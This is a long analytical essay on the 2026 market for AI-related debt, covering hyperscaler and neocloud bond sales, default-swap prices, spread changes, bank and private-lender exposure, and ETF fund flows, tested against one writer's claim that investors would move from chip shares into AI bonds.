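Later that month the price of five-year default swaps on Oracle reached a record 212 basis points, or $212,000 a year to insure $10 million of its bonds, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). Axios linked the jump to cheap open-source AI models from China, which might make renting out computing power less profitable.

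Traders often convert a swap price into a rough probability of default. They usually assume that lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar, so the seller of the swap pays the other 60. A yearly premium of 2.12% then implies a default rate of 2.12% ÷ 0.6, or about 3.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of a default within five years is 1 − e^(−5 × 0.035), or about 16%.

The 16% is far above the historical rate of 2.31% for companies rated BBB-. But a swap's price also depends on how willing investors are to bear the risk, so 16% isn't the rate traders actually expected. Banks that have lent to a company buy swaps to protect themselves, so the price can rise when they lend more, even if nobody thinks the borrower has become riskier.

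The price of Nvidia's default swaps also reached a record around the start of August, according to the market blog post *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record* (Mark, 2026). A record price can still be low, and Nvidia's debt was tiny next to its market value. Long bonds from weaker borrowers gave a clearer signal. Mark put the yield on SpaceX's 30-year bonds at 7.3% and on Oracle's long bonds at almost 7.8%, whereas Nvidia had borrowed for 30 years at 5.63% in June.

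Even Alphabet had to offer investors a concession (extra yield) of 10 to 15 basis points when it sold bonds in August, CTV News (2026) reported, though analysts thought the sale went well. The long-run average in Siani's data on US companies is 8 basis points. Hyperscalers had sold $220 billion of debt by 10 August, compared with $12.5 billion in the same period of 2025. George Catrambone, head of fixed income for the Americas at the fund manager DWS, said investors were starting to ask for larger concessions as the volume grew.

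### A split market in September

By late September, investors in highly rated bonds were competing for debt from banks and industrial companies but were cautious about anything connected with AI, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, cited bonds that had financed pharmaceutical and insurance takeovers, which drew strong demand with little or no concession because buyers still had cash and wanted to lend it to someone other than a hyperscaler.

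The portfolio managers told Reuters they were worried about how much more debt hyperscalers would issue, not about defaults. Goldman Sachs then expected hyperscalers to sell $420 billion of bonds in 2027, 60% more than in 2026. Investors who believed that forecast had a good reason to wait, because hyperscalers would probably have to offer higher yields in 2027 to sell that many bonds. If they did, bonds bought earlier would pay less than new ones and fall in price, even if the companies were as sound as ever.

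Colby Stilson of the investment firm Brown Advisory gave a second reason for caution, a "lack of visibility" into what the companies would earn on this spending. That uncertainty matters most to anyone lending against a single data center, a part of the market that was already showing strain. Campbell's *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* describes a weak deal linked to Jane Street, a trading firm rich enough to be a major customer for AI computing and an investor in CoreWeave.

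In September, the bonds in most demand came from companies that had nothing to do with AI. This fits poorly with Jain's third claim, because if AI's need for money were pulling investors toward AI debt, they should have been bidding hardest for AI bonds.

### CoreWeave and Meta in October

CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell sharply in mid-October. Its chief executive pointed to a large backlog of signed contracts, but the shares and bonds fell further on 15 October, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). Phillips and Peck (2026) described the company in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* as an early warning of trouble in the AI trade.

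The price of one of CoreWeave's five-year bonds had fallen 16% since July, and its yield had risen from 10% to 15%, according to a press report quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). Investors usually call a bond distressed when it yields at least ten percentage points more than Treasuries, and this one was roughly at that threshold. CoreWeave's credit default swaps implied a more than 60% chance that the company would default within five years.

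CoreWeave's backlog didn't reassure lenders, because the company has to borrow before it can deliver on its contracts. In the previous section's example, Northfield's $1 billion data center earned $90 million a year and carried an $850 million loan. Interest would be about $47 million a year at 5.5% and $85 million at 10%, so the project would still make money. At 15%, interest would be about $128 million, and every new data center would lose money however many customers had signed up. When lenders fear a default, they charge more interest, which makes a default more likely.

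CoreWeave could escape this by finding cheaper financing or building less. Elon Musk warned in October that hundreds of neoclouds might fail because they couldn't raise new funds, 金融界 reported. Musk runs SpaceX, which also borrows to build AI infrastructure and would face less competition if neoclouds failed.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would spend about $825 billion on leases and contracts for computing power and other AI infrastructure. Meta's shares fell more than 9% that week, and the cost of insuring its debt rose to the record mentioned earlier. Meta has to make the promised payments out of the same cash flow that pays its bondholders, so the commitments make its bonds a little riskier. The bondholders didn't agree to the commitments and receive no extra interest for the added risk.

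The cost of insuring other hyperscalers and chipmakers rose too. CDX, an index of default swaps on US investment-grade companies, reached 64.4 basis points during trading that Friday, its highest since March, according to 鲍. At that price, insuring $10 million of debt spread across the index cost $64,400 a year, less than a third of what insuring the same amount of Oracle's debt had cost in July. Yields on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, averaged 15.85%, which was the highest since 2020 and about what CoreWeave was paying.

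### $67 billion in about a week

The hyperscalers kept borrowing. They sold about $67 billion of bonds in about a week to early November, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of research by Goldman's Amanda Lynam. In *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, Moltzen (2026) counted a similar total: $50 billion and €15 billion from four companies between 29 October and 5 November.

Wallstreetcn reported that Microsoft sold more than $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bonds since 2017. But Brill's figures from the end of November show Microsoft as the only big hyperscaler that issued no debt in 2026.

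After that week, Goldman put the hyperscalers' bond sales for the year so far at $296 billion. Mark noted in August that Goldman had forecast $250 billion for the whole of 2026. Brill's count was lower, at about $229 billion. On either count, the hyperscalers borrowed at about the pace that Jain's article implied.

Goldman gave two reasons for the surge. The five companies together spent more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Alphabet's free cash flow alone was minus $9.1 billion, according to Moltzen. Some companies were also borrowing early for 2027 because they knew investors might not always be willing to lend. Early borrowing fits the later forecasts from Citi and Barclays that the biggest technology companies will sell fewer bonds in 2027. But Goldman raised its 2027 forecast for hyperscalers to $440 billion and expected about $300 billion more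 in bonds and loans for individual projects.

The companies paid more to borrow so quickly. In the first days of November, the average concession on AI bonds was about 18 basis points, compared with less than 7 for other borrowers and an average of about 8 for AI bonds since the start of 2025. Companies paid 30 basis points in the Covid crisis, so the market was strained but far from closed.

A concession doesn't always make money for the buyer. On a new ten-year bond, 18 basis points are worth about $14 per $1,000 if the yield falls to that of the company's old bonds. But the old bonds may fall in price until they yield as much as the new ones. New buyers then gain nothing, and existing holders lose about $14 per $1,000. This is more likely when investors expect another large sale within months, and Goldman thought old bonds were already falling to match the new yields.

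By then, US investment-grade bonds of all kinds had returned only 0.1 percentage points more than Treasuries for the year, and high-yield bonds had returned no more than Treasuries. A small rise in spreads can produce such a result. A spread of 85 basis points pays about 0.7% over ten months. If the average bond has a duration of 7, a rise of 9 basis points in the spread lowers prices by about 0.6%, leaving an excess return of about 0.1%.

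The borrowers had already received most of the $67 billion when technology shares had their worst day of the year on 5 November, after the Democrats' election victory made investors worry about limits on data centers. Goldman's economists thought the election was unlikely to change federal rules, but they thought state and local bans could affect about 45% of planned US data center capacity. Such bans would hurt lenders to unfinished projects, but could help the owners of finished data centers and their lenders, because those data centers would face less new competition.

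### What 110 AI bonds showed by December

The best evidence on how different AI lenders did is a Reuters analysis from early December, described in The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026). Reuters used London Stock Exchange Group data on 110 bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033 to measure how much their spreads had risen over three months. 中财网 adds the analysis's figure for neoclouds.

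| Borrower | Median rise in spread (basis points) | Rough effect on price |
|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds such as CoreWeave | 557 | −19% |
| Oracle | 178 | −7% |
| Data center projects | 118 | −5% |
| Chipmakers | 30 | −1% |
| Hyperscalers, including Oracle | 18 | −0.7% |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 | −0.6% |

The price effects are estimates for a bond with a duration of about 4, which is typical for these maturities. They leave out interest payments and any change in Treasury yields.

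Reuters reported medians, so Oracle barely affects the figure for hyperscalers as a group. The median is the middle bond, and it stays about the same whether Oracle's spreads rise by 50 basis points or 500. An investor who owned equal amounts of all five companies' bonds would have seen an average rise of about 48 basis points, because Oracle, whose spreads rose by 178, would make up a fifth of the holdings. The figures also cover only three months and leave out the summer, when Oracle's default swaps had already hit a record.

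Oracle's spreads rose far more because its debts are much larger relative to the cash it generates. At the end of November, its default swaps cost 356 basis points, compared with 1,314 for CoreWeave, according to *The AI Boom Now Has Two Markets. Only One Is Flashing Red*, an AI-assisted article in The Culled Criterion. By the same method as before, these prices imply five-year default probabilities of about 26% for Oracle and 67% for CoreWeave. Someone who bought protection on $10 million of Oracle's debt in July could have sold it in November for a profit of roughly $500,000. This bet against the lenders was one of the better AI trades of the year.

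Data center projects fell less than neoclouds, perhaps because many of them have a strong tenant. Hut 8's Beacon Point bond paid a spread of 165 basis points in June. If its spread rose by as much as the median project's, a buyer in December would get 283 basis points for lending against the same building and lease. The data center would also be six months closer to completion, which slightly reduces the risk.

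Broadcom had the highest bond spreads of any chipmaker, according to 中财网, because it has guaranteed many of its customers' leases. That is a bad sign for Nvidia's lenders, because Nvidia has also given a guarantee for the OpenAI affiliate in Ohio. Nvidia is much richer than Broadcom, but investors who bought its bonds in June have since taken on some of the same risk.

Investors were clearly distinguishing strong borrowers from weak ones. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about a general credit crisis, since investors tend to sell everything in a panic. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, is less reassured, because many different deals depend on the same customer. The Reuters figures aren't enough to settle this, because they cover three months in which investors became nervous about AI but the hyperscalers kept spending.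 The risk would be properly tested if Meta or Microsoft cut its orders and left many landlords short of rent at once.

### Losses that had nothing to do with credit

Investors who had lent to strong companies in June lost more from rising Treasury yields than from doubts about AI. Nvidia's bond due in 2036, for example, yielded 4.97% when Nvidia sold it, half a percentage point more than the ten-year Treasury's 4.47%. Investors paid about $998 for each $1,000 of face value.

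The ten-year Treasury yield peaked at 5.14% on a Monday in October and fell below 5% later that week. If Nvidia's spread had still been half a point at the peak, its bond would have yielded 5.64% and its price would have been about $948. Investors would have lost 5% even if they trusted Nvidia as much as before. Someone who bought a ten-year Treasury on the same day in June would have lost about as much.

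By 1 December the Treasury yield was 5.05%. The table shows what Nvidia's bond would then have been worth in two cases. In the second, its spread rises by 30 basis points, the median for chipmakers in the Reuters analysis.

| Nvidia's 2036 bond on 1 December | Spread unchanged | Spread up 30 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 5.55% | 5.85% |
| Calculated price | $956 | $935 |
| Interest earned since June | $23 | $23 |
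| Total loss per bond | $19 | $40 |

After Nvidia's troubles in November, the actual price was probably closer to the figure in the second column, or below it. But even a $40 loss is 4%, far less than Nvidia's shareholders had lost.

Nearly all of the losses for CoreWeave's lenders, by contrast, came from fear of default. Its bond's yield rose five percentage points between July and October, while the ten-year Treasury yield was less than 0.7 points above its June level at the October peak. A five-year bond with a 10% coupon that traded at $1,000 in July would be worth about $830 at a 15% yield and about $745 at 18%, which is near where The Culled Criterion put CoreWeave's 2031 bonds at the end of November.

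An investor who took Jain's headline literally and bought the safest AI bonds lost money, mostly because of interest rates. They could have avoided nearly all of that loss by buying bonds that matured in a year or two. An investor who sought a higher yield lost much more, and short maturities would have helped less, since a company can default on a two-year bond as easily as on a ten-year one.

### What the banks earned and risked

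JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had many large bond sales to compete for. By early November, companies had sold 27 investment-grade bonds of $10 billion or more in the US market, worth $501 billion in total. That was about 2.5 times the total for deals of this size a year earlier. AI accounted for 14 of the 27 deals and about $330 billion of the total.

Banks report their fees from arranging debt as a single figure for all industries, so the AI portion has to be estimated. At the 0.19% fee Nvidia's banks earned, the 14 deals would have brought in about $630 million, and at 0.5%, $1.65 billion. If JPMorgan earned a fifth of the higher figure, it would have received $330 million, less than 1% of its 2025 profit. Smaller bonds, loans and riskier deals would add to this, but probably not enough to matter much to the bank's shareholders.

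The banks keep these fees even if the bonds later fall in price, but they can lose money on loans they haven't yet sold. In late October bankers were finding it harder to sell AI debt to insurers and other investors, according to 金融界. For example, a bank might commit to lend a developer $1 billion for five years at 9%, planning to sell the loan within weeks. If investors then want 11%, the loan is worth about $925 million. The bank can sell it and lose about $75 million, several times its fee, or keep it and have less money for other loans.

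Banks were already pulling back in mid-October, and some financiers had begun to say openly that they doubted the AI spending would pay off, according to Mills's *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (2026). In November, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), which summarized a Reuters report, banks were asking for tougher terms even when a hyperscaler had guaranteed the debt, and some neoclouds had shelved plans to sell bonds. Banks earn no fees on bond sales that are shelved.

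The pullback was selective, though. Big technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars in the same week that bankers were complaining. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, warned its clients that the pullback could spread even to technology giants, because they back so many other companies' projects. It didn't predict a credit crunch, but was more concerned about later years, when companies would need trillions of dollars and fund managers might not want to hold that much AI debt.

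Jain's fourth claim was about half right for the banks. They did get the business, and arranging AI debt was better than owning it. But AI fees are too small to have made bank shares a good substitute for Nvidia's in June, and bank shares also respond to interest rates, losses on ordinary loans and trading profits. AI bonds probably explain little of July's gain in financial shares.

### Private lenders and the next round of loans

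The position of Apollo, Blackstone and Blue Owl is harder to judge, because private loans rarely trade. When CoreWeave's bonds fall by a fifth, anyone can see it within the hour. The manager of a private fund estimates the value of a similar loan, usually once a quarter, and may reasonably mark it down little or not at all if the borrower is still paying interest. Losses in private credit therefore tend to show up months after losses in the bond market. They may also be smaller, since many private loans are better secured.

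A fall in bond prices can help private lenders that still have money to lend. An infrastructure fund that lent to a neocloud at 9% in June could have charged much more by waiting until November, when banks were asking for tougher terms and the bond market was nearly closed to weak borrowers. Jain may have been right about private lenders but several months early. However, they raise much of their money from insurers and pension funds, and insurers were becoming less willing to take on AI debt. Apollo is partly protected because it owns a large insurer, Athene, but there is a limit to how much of its policyholders' money Athene can put into data centers.

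CoreWeave has said it will avoid expensive unsecured borrowing and instead borrow more cheaply against its Nvidia chips, according to 中财网. Banks and private firms make such loans, so this is new business for companies on Jain's list, but it could hurt CoreWeave's existing bondholders.

If a neocloud owes bondholders $600 million and its assets would fetch $450 million in a bankruptcy, the bondholders would get back 75 cents on the dollar. If the company first borrowed $300 million against its chips and used the money to cover losses, the new lender would be repaid first, leaving the bondholders $150 million, or 25 cents on the dollar. They would recover more if the company spent the $300 million on new chips that held their value, but chips have tended to lose value.

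The losses so far are mostly falls in price. The News International and 中财网 describe a selloff and mention no borrower that has missed a payment, though a small developer could default on a private loan without much notice. If CoreWeave pays everything it owes, an investor who bought its bonds in July and holds them until they are repaid will get the full return they expected, and someone who bought at a yield of 18% will earn far more. At that yield, a buyer of many such bonds would still match the return on Treasuries if about one in six of the borrowers defaulted every year.

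## How the argument was received and where investors' money went

The response to the article and the fund data offer little evidence that investors moved money out of chip shares and into AI bonds, the shift that Jain's third claim implied. AI lenders had a poor autumn, but that alone does not rule out such a shift.

The article itself drew almost no visible response. The brokerage Webull carried the Benzinga text on its Hong Kong site the same day. The comment section on the Benzinga page shows no comments, and no named analyst appears to have cited, endorsed or disputed the article. Short market articles rarely get a published reply, so the lack of response isn't evidence for or against Jain's argument.

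Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, had already made a similar point, according to the news site crypto.news, with figures showing that AI accounted for nearly half of all investment-grade bond sales. The Bank of England's figure for the five hyperscalers was just over 15%, so Slok must have counted many more companies as AI borrowers. Jain lists Apollo among the possible winners.

Four days after Jain's article, Universal Asset Owners' *You own the AI build-out. Now you're lending to it* (2026) also called the buildout a "credit story", but presented this as a danger to the financial system. Both pieces discussed Nvidia's bond, so the writers may have arrived at the phrase independently.

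### Opportunity, cost or hidden risk

Jain presented bonds as an opportunity. Other writers also connected AI with bonds in May and June 2026, but they were mostly worried about bonds, even if their headlines alone might suggest that they agreed with Jain.

Nigel Green of deVere, quoted in The Daily Brit, saw bonds as a cost to shareholders and warned that higher Treasury yields could push share prices down. If a company pays out all its profits, a fair price for its shares is roughly next year's earnings divided by (r − g), where r is the return investors demand and g is the growth rate they expect. When r is 2.5 percentage points above g, the price is 40 times earnings. If Treasury yields rise by half a point and investors demand half a point more from shares too, the gap becomes 3 points and the price falls to 33 times earnings, a 17% loss for shareholders even though the company is doing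 as well as before.

CNBC's *AI buildout gives tech investors new reasons to watch bond market* also covered the cost of the borrowing. It comes closest to Jain's argument when it quotes Jeff Kilburg, the chief executive of KKM Financial, on "insatiable demand" for AI-related funding. But Kilburg meant that AI companies wanted to borrow, which doesn't show that investors wanted to switch from shares to bonds.

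Farran, writing for the financial news service Finimize, saw a hidden risk because people who owned AI shares would increasingly own AI debt too, through their bond funds. Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors* described the same concern in late November.

These views are compatible. A higher yield costs the borrower's shareholders money and pays new lenders more, while index funds buy the debt automatically. Only Jain's claim depends on investors changing what they own.

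### What would show that money had moved

A month before the article, fund managers were still heavily committed to chips. In a May survey by BofA Global Research (2026), part of Bank of America, 73% of managers called owning semiconductor shares the most crowded trade. Managers' bond holdings were the lowest relative to their benchmarks since June 2022. BofA said a contrarian would now buy bonds and trim technology shares. This is close to Jain's headline, but it was the opposite of what most managers were doing.

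Evidence that this had changed could come from order books for new bonds, money entering corporate-bond funds, money leaving chip funds, or trading in default swaps.

SpaceX, Meta and Oracle each sold about $25 billion of bonds in 2026, as Nvidia did, and each drew more than Nvidia's $85 billion of orders. The SpaceX figure comes from Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* (2026), and those for Meta and Oracle come from Universal Asset Owners' *Who Gets Crowded Out When Big Tech Borrows a Trillion* (2026).

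| Borrower | Orders | Orders per dollar sold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About $85 billion | 3.4 |
| SpaceX | Nearly $89 billion | 3.6 |
| Meta | About $96 billion | 3.8 |
| Oracle | About $129 billion | 5.2 |

Oracle had by far the largest order book, but by December its bonds had lost much more value than those of the other hyperscalers. Heavy demand for a bond sale evidently doesn't mean that the bonds will keep their value.

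One reason is that investors often ask for more than they want. For example, a fund that wants $50 million of a popular bond and expects to receive a third of its order might ask for $150 million. If every fund does the same, $25 billion of real demand becomes $75 billion of orders. This practice has a limit, because a fund that receives a larger share of its order than it expected may get more than it can afford.

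The Monexus (2026), a small news site, raised a different doubt on the day of Nvidia's sale. It argued that many of the orders came from hedge funds and other short-term traders who wanted a quick profit and had little interest in Nvidia's credit. This is plausible, but the site gave no breakdown of who received the bonds. MEXC's *Nvidia's $25B Bond Sale* (2026), a Crypto Daily article that the crypto exchange reposted, instead treated the orders as proof that large long-term investors believed in AI, and the falling spread as a sign of confidence.

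The spread is the stronger evidence in that argument, because investors who stay in a sale while the yield drops accept a lower return, whereas a fund that pads its order risks only getting too many bonds. But even when a fund wants all the bonds it orders, the order doesn't show whether the money came out of chip shares.

Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) report how much money enters and leaves them. These flows are better evidence of where investors' money went than prices are. Every investor who sells Nvidia shares sells them to somebody else, so a falling price shows that buyers have become less willing to pay, not that a particular group of investors has left, as a fund's outflow does. However, fund data don't cover insurers and pension funds that buy bonds directly.

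Heavy trading in default swaps on Oracle or Meta would show that investors were paying attention to AI credit, but the published figures cover only prices, not the amount traded. In any case, a rush to buy protection against default would be a move away from AI lending.

### June to September

Investors bought both AI shares and corporate bonds in the month Jain's article appeared. US investment-grade corporate bond ETFs took in $11 billion, according to State Street figures in *US-listed ETFs smash records* (Randall, 2026). Technology ETFs took in $13 billion, although technology shares fell 3.3% that month. Funds specializing in robotics and AI had their first monthly outflow in more than a year, which fits Jain's claim, but the outflow was small compared with the inflow to technology funds overall.

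The $11 billion is also weak evidence of interest in AI debt. The five hyperscalers made up only 3% of the US investment-grade market at the end of 2025. If the ETFs held bonds in that proportion, about $330 million of the $11 billion went to hyperscalers. Even if the hyperscalers' share had doubled by June, the amount would still be well under $1 billion. Nvidia alone sold $25 billion of bonds that month, so ETF investors can't have been the main new source of money for AI.

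Demand for convertible bonds supports Jain's argument a little better. ETFs holding them took in $3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous 11 years combined. They had returned 21%, compared with 0.6% for bonds in general. But companies in many industries sell convertibles, so only some of this money went to AI. Convertibles also let the lender share in a rising stock price, which may explain the unusual interest in them.

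European investors also put money into both bond and technology funds in the second quarter. Bond funds took in more than equity funds as investors worried about inflation and the conflict in the Middle East, while technology funds had record inflows, helped by SpaceX's stock-market debut (Morningstar, *Bond Funds Lead Q2 Inflows; SpaceX Drives Record Quarter for Tech Funds*, 2026).

In July, a single large withdrawal briefly made it seem that investors were abandoning corporate bonds. US investment-grade bond funds had a record weekly outflow of $7.1 billion, but Nordqvist (2026) pointed out in *One fund transaction may have sent the wrong signal about bond investors* that this included one withdrawal of $8.2 billion. Without it, the funds would have had an inflow of about $1.1 billion. Reuters' *US investment-grade bond funds see $7 billion record weekly outflows* (2026) attributed the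 outflow to an oil-driven inflation scare that pushed up Treasury yields, but one large client can move a lot of money for reasons unrelated to the market.

Chip shares were falling at the time. Investors were moving out of semiconductors, as Jain had predicted, but they seem mostly to have bought other shares rather than bonds. In *Rotation, not reckoning*, Gupta and Roberts (2026) described money going into sectors that had lagged in the first half of the year. The S&P 500 was just below its record, and a version of the index that gives every company equal weight had reached a new high.

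Bond funds became more popular in September, when US ETFs took in $151 billion. *ETF inflows hit record $1.54 trillion as investors rethink portfolios* (Randall, 2026) lists short-term government funds among the main reasons for the year's record inflows. Investors usually buy these funds to keep cash safe. Meanwhile, buyers of individual corporate bonds competed for almost anything that wasn't AI.

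### The October rush into Treasuries

October fit Jain's headline better than any other month. By late October, bond ETFs had taken in about $58 billion that month, or 38% of all ETF inflows, according to Bloomberg data cited by 鲍. Jeffrey Blazek, an investment chief at Neuberger Berman, called the shift a complete reversal, with money rushing into Treasuries as the AI trade fell.

Treasuries had not protected investors well earlier in the year, and in July, for example, they lost value alongside AI shares. But in one week in mid-October, the ten-year yield fell about 17 basis points while the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, lost 5.5%. The two reportedly hadn't fallen that far in the same week since April 2025. Bonds rose on 15 October even though wholesale prices had gone up faster than economists expected, which would normally hurt them. Mike Thompson of Little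 Harbor Advisors told MarketWatch that a cut in AI spending could slow the economy dramatically, which would let Treasuries rise despite the inflation.

In *Bonds Rally Ignores Oil as AI Stocks Stumble. Is That a Signal?*, Spivak (2026) offered another explanation: if doubts about AI lead the hyperscalers to borrow less, Treasuries face less competition for savings and their prices rise.

Under either explanation, investors who bought Treasuries expected less spending on AI, and under Spivak's they also expected less borrowing. Jain was right that many investors would want to sell chip shares and that some of them would buy bonds. But Jain had predicted that AI's need for money would draw investors to the companies' debt, and in October they bought government debt because they doubted that the companies would keep spending.

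Green's argument also fitted October badly. If higher Treasury yields were the main threat to AI shares, the shares should have risen when yields fell. Instead, AI shares and the ten-year yield moved in the same direction for nine weeks in a row, the longest such run since the launch of ChatGPT. Worries about AI were affecting Treasury yields as well as being affected by them.

#### Was the rally misleading?

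Steven Barrow, a strategist at Standard Bank, thought the rally was misleading. He reportedly expected inflation to cause more trouble for Treasuries and saw a long-term shift of money from government bonds into shares.

Part of the rally also came from traders who had bet against Treasuries and may have had no view on AI. Their bets had reached extreme levels before the rally. A trader who makes this bet sells bonds or futures contracts and has to buy them back later. If prices rise, the losses can force the trader to buy quickly, which pushes prices up further.

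By 1 December the ten-year yield was back at 5.05%, up from 4.97% after the late-October rally. Someone who bought a ten-year Treasury at 4.97% had roughly broken even, since the interest nearly made up for a small fall in price. So far, Barrow was right that the rally wasn't the start of a lasting rise. But most people who wanted to escape the AI sell-off would have been happy to break even, because chip shares fell another 11.7% in November.

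#### What the record contained

Bond ETFs took in a record $71.0 billion in October, according to TD Securities figures in *US ETF flows hit $204BN in October as fixed income sets record* (Randall, 2026). The details are weaker evidence than the total that investors fled AI for Treasuries.

About $43 billion, or 61%, went into funds that hold either a broad mix of bonds or the debt of US states and cities. High-yield corporate bond funds received only $1.9 billion, although AI companies had accounted for about two-fifths of that market's new borrowing in the first half of the year.

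Much of the money was also moving into bond ETFs from bond mutual funds, which don't trade on an exchange. Morningstar's *US Fund Flows* (2026), which covers both, reports that investors put about $21 billion into municipal-bond ETFs and took about the same amount out of municipal-bond mutual funds. They put about $75 billion into taxable-bond ETFs and withdrew about $35 billion from the equivalent mutual funds. Bond funds overall therefore gained roughly $40 billion, which is a good month but far less than the ETFs alone took in. Morningstar's ETF totals are higher than TD Securities', presumably because the two classify funds differently.

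Government-bond funds received nearly $11 billion of that. Two chip ETFs took in $13.8 billion in the same month, including $9.0 billion in a fund that aims to triple the daily movement of chip shares. So while professional investors were talking about getting out of AI, other investors were buying chip shares because they had become cheaper. The buyers of the tripled fund were probably short-term traders, so their purchases are weak evidence of long-term confidence. Investors withdrew $2.1 billion from another fund, which holds memory-chip makers, in its third monthly outflow in a row, according to *Semiconductor and Memory Stocks Weigh on ETF Returns Globally in October* (Paoli, 2026).

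### November and early December

Bond funds took in less than half as much in November as in October, according to TD Securities' figures in *U.S. ETF inflows hit $202B for second straight month* (Randall, 2026). They should have taken in more if falling chip shares were driving investors into bonds, because Nvidia's shares lost 25.4% in November and were down more than 38% at their lowest point, on the 20th (Paoli, 2026, *ETFs Felt the Sting of Nvidia’s Volatility in November*). *ETF market surges past $15 trillion in a selloff-driven week* (Randall, 2026) reported that ETFs still took in $33.9 billion in the week to 20 November as investors looked for safer holdings.

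| Net money into US ETFs, in billions | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| All ETFs | $203.8 | $202.4 |
| Share funds | $131.8 | $177.6 |
| Bond funds | $71.0 | $33.6 |
| Bond funds' part of the total | 35% | 17% |

Bond buyers had also become more cautious. Treasury funds received $13.1 billion, and $4.6 billion of that went into a single fund whose bonds mature within three months. Such a fund is close to a bank deposit, and investors use it more to hold cash while they wait than to invest.

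Vanguard's S&P 500 ETF took in $45.4 billion, by far the most of any fund. AI companies made up about half of that index in June. Even if their share had fallen to 40% by November, about $18 billion of the money would have gone into AI shares, more than all Treasury ETFs received. Some of the fund's new money came from people who had sold individual shares at a loss to reduce their taxes and wanted to stay in the market. Someone who sold Nvidia and bought the fund would have owned Nvidia again through it, in a smaller amount.

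Holding bonds reduced investors' losses in November. A global portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds lost 1.49% that month, by Paoli's figures, while an S&P 500 fund lost 3.1%. Investors withdrew another $2.6 billion from the memory-chip fund. They were leaving that part of the AI trade month after month, but the flows don't show that they were lending to AI companies instead.

### Investment or gauge?

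Investors put a lot of money into AI through credit in 2026, when the hyperscalers sold well over $200 billion of bonds. But most of that money probably came from insurers, pension funds and bond funds that would otherwise have bought other companies' debt. By autumn these buyers wanted extra yield to buy more. Jain's third claim depended on new buyers coming from the stock market, and there is little sign that they did.

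Even investors who didn't own AI bonds paid more attention to them. In October Cameron Dawson, the investment chief at NewEdge Wealth, reportedly cited stress in corporate credit indexes as one reason to seek the relative safety of Treasuries. In BofA Global Research's May survey, 34% of fund managers had already named AI hyperscalers as the most likely source of a credit crisis, the second most common answer after lenders outside the banking system.

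Most investors had come to use AI credit to gauge AI's risks, much more than as a new way to profit from AI. Brill thinks the availability of credit could also determine how fast companies build. If lenders to a neocloud demand 15% interest, some of its data centers will never open, and Nvidia will sell fewer chips.
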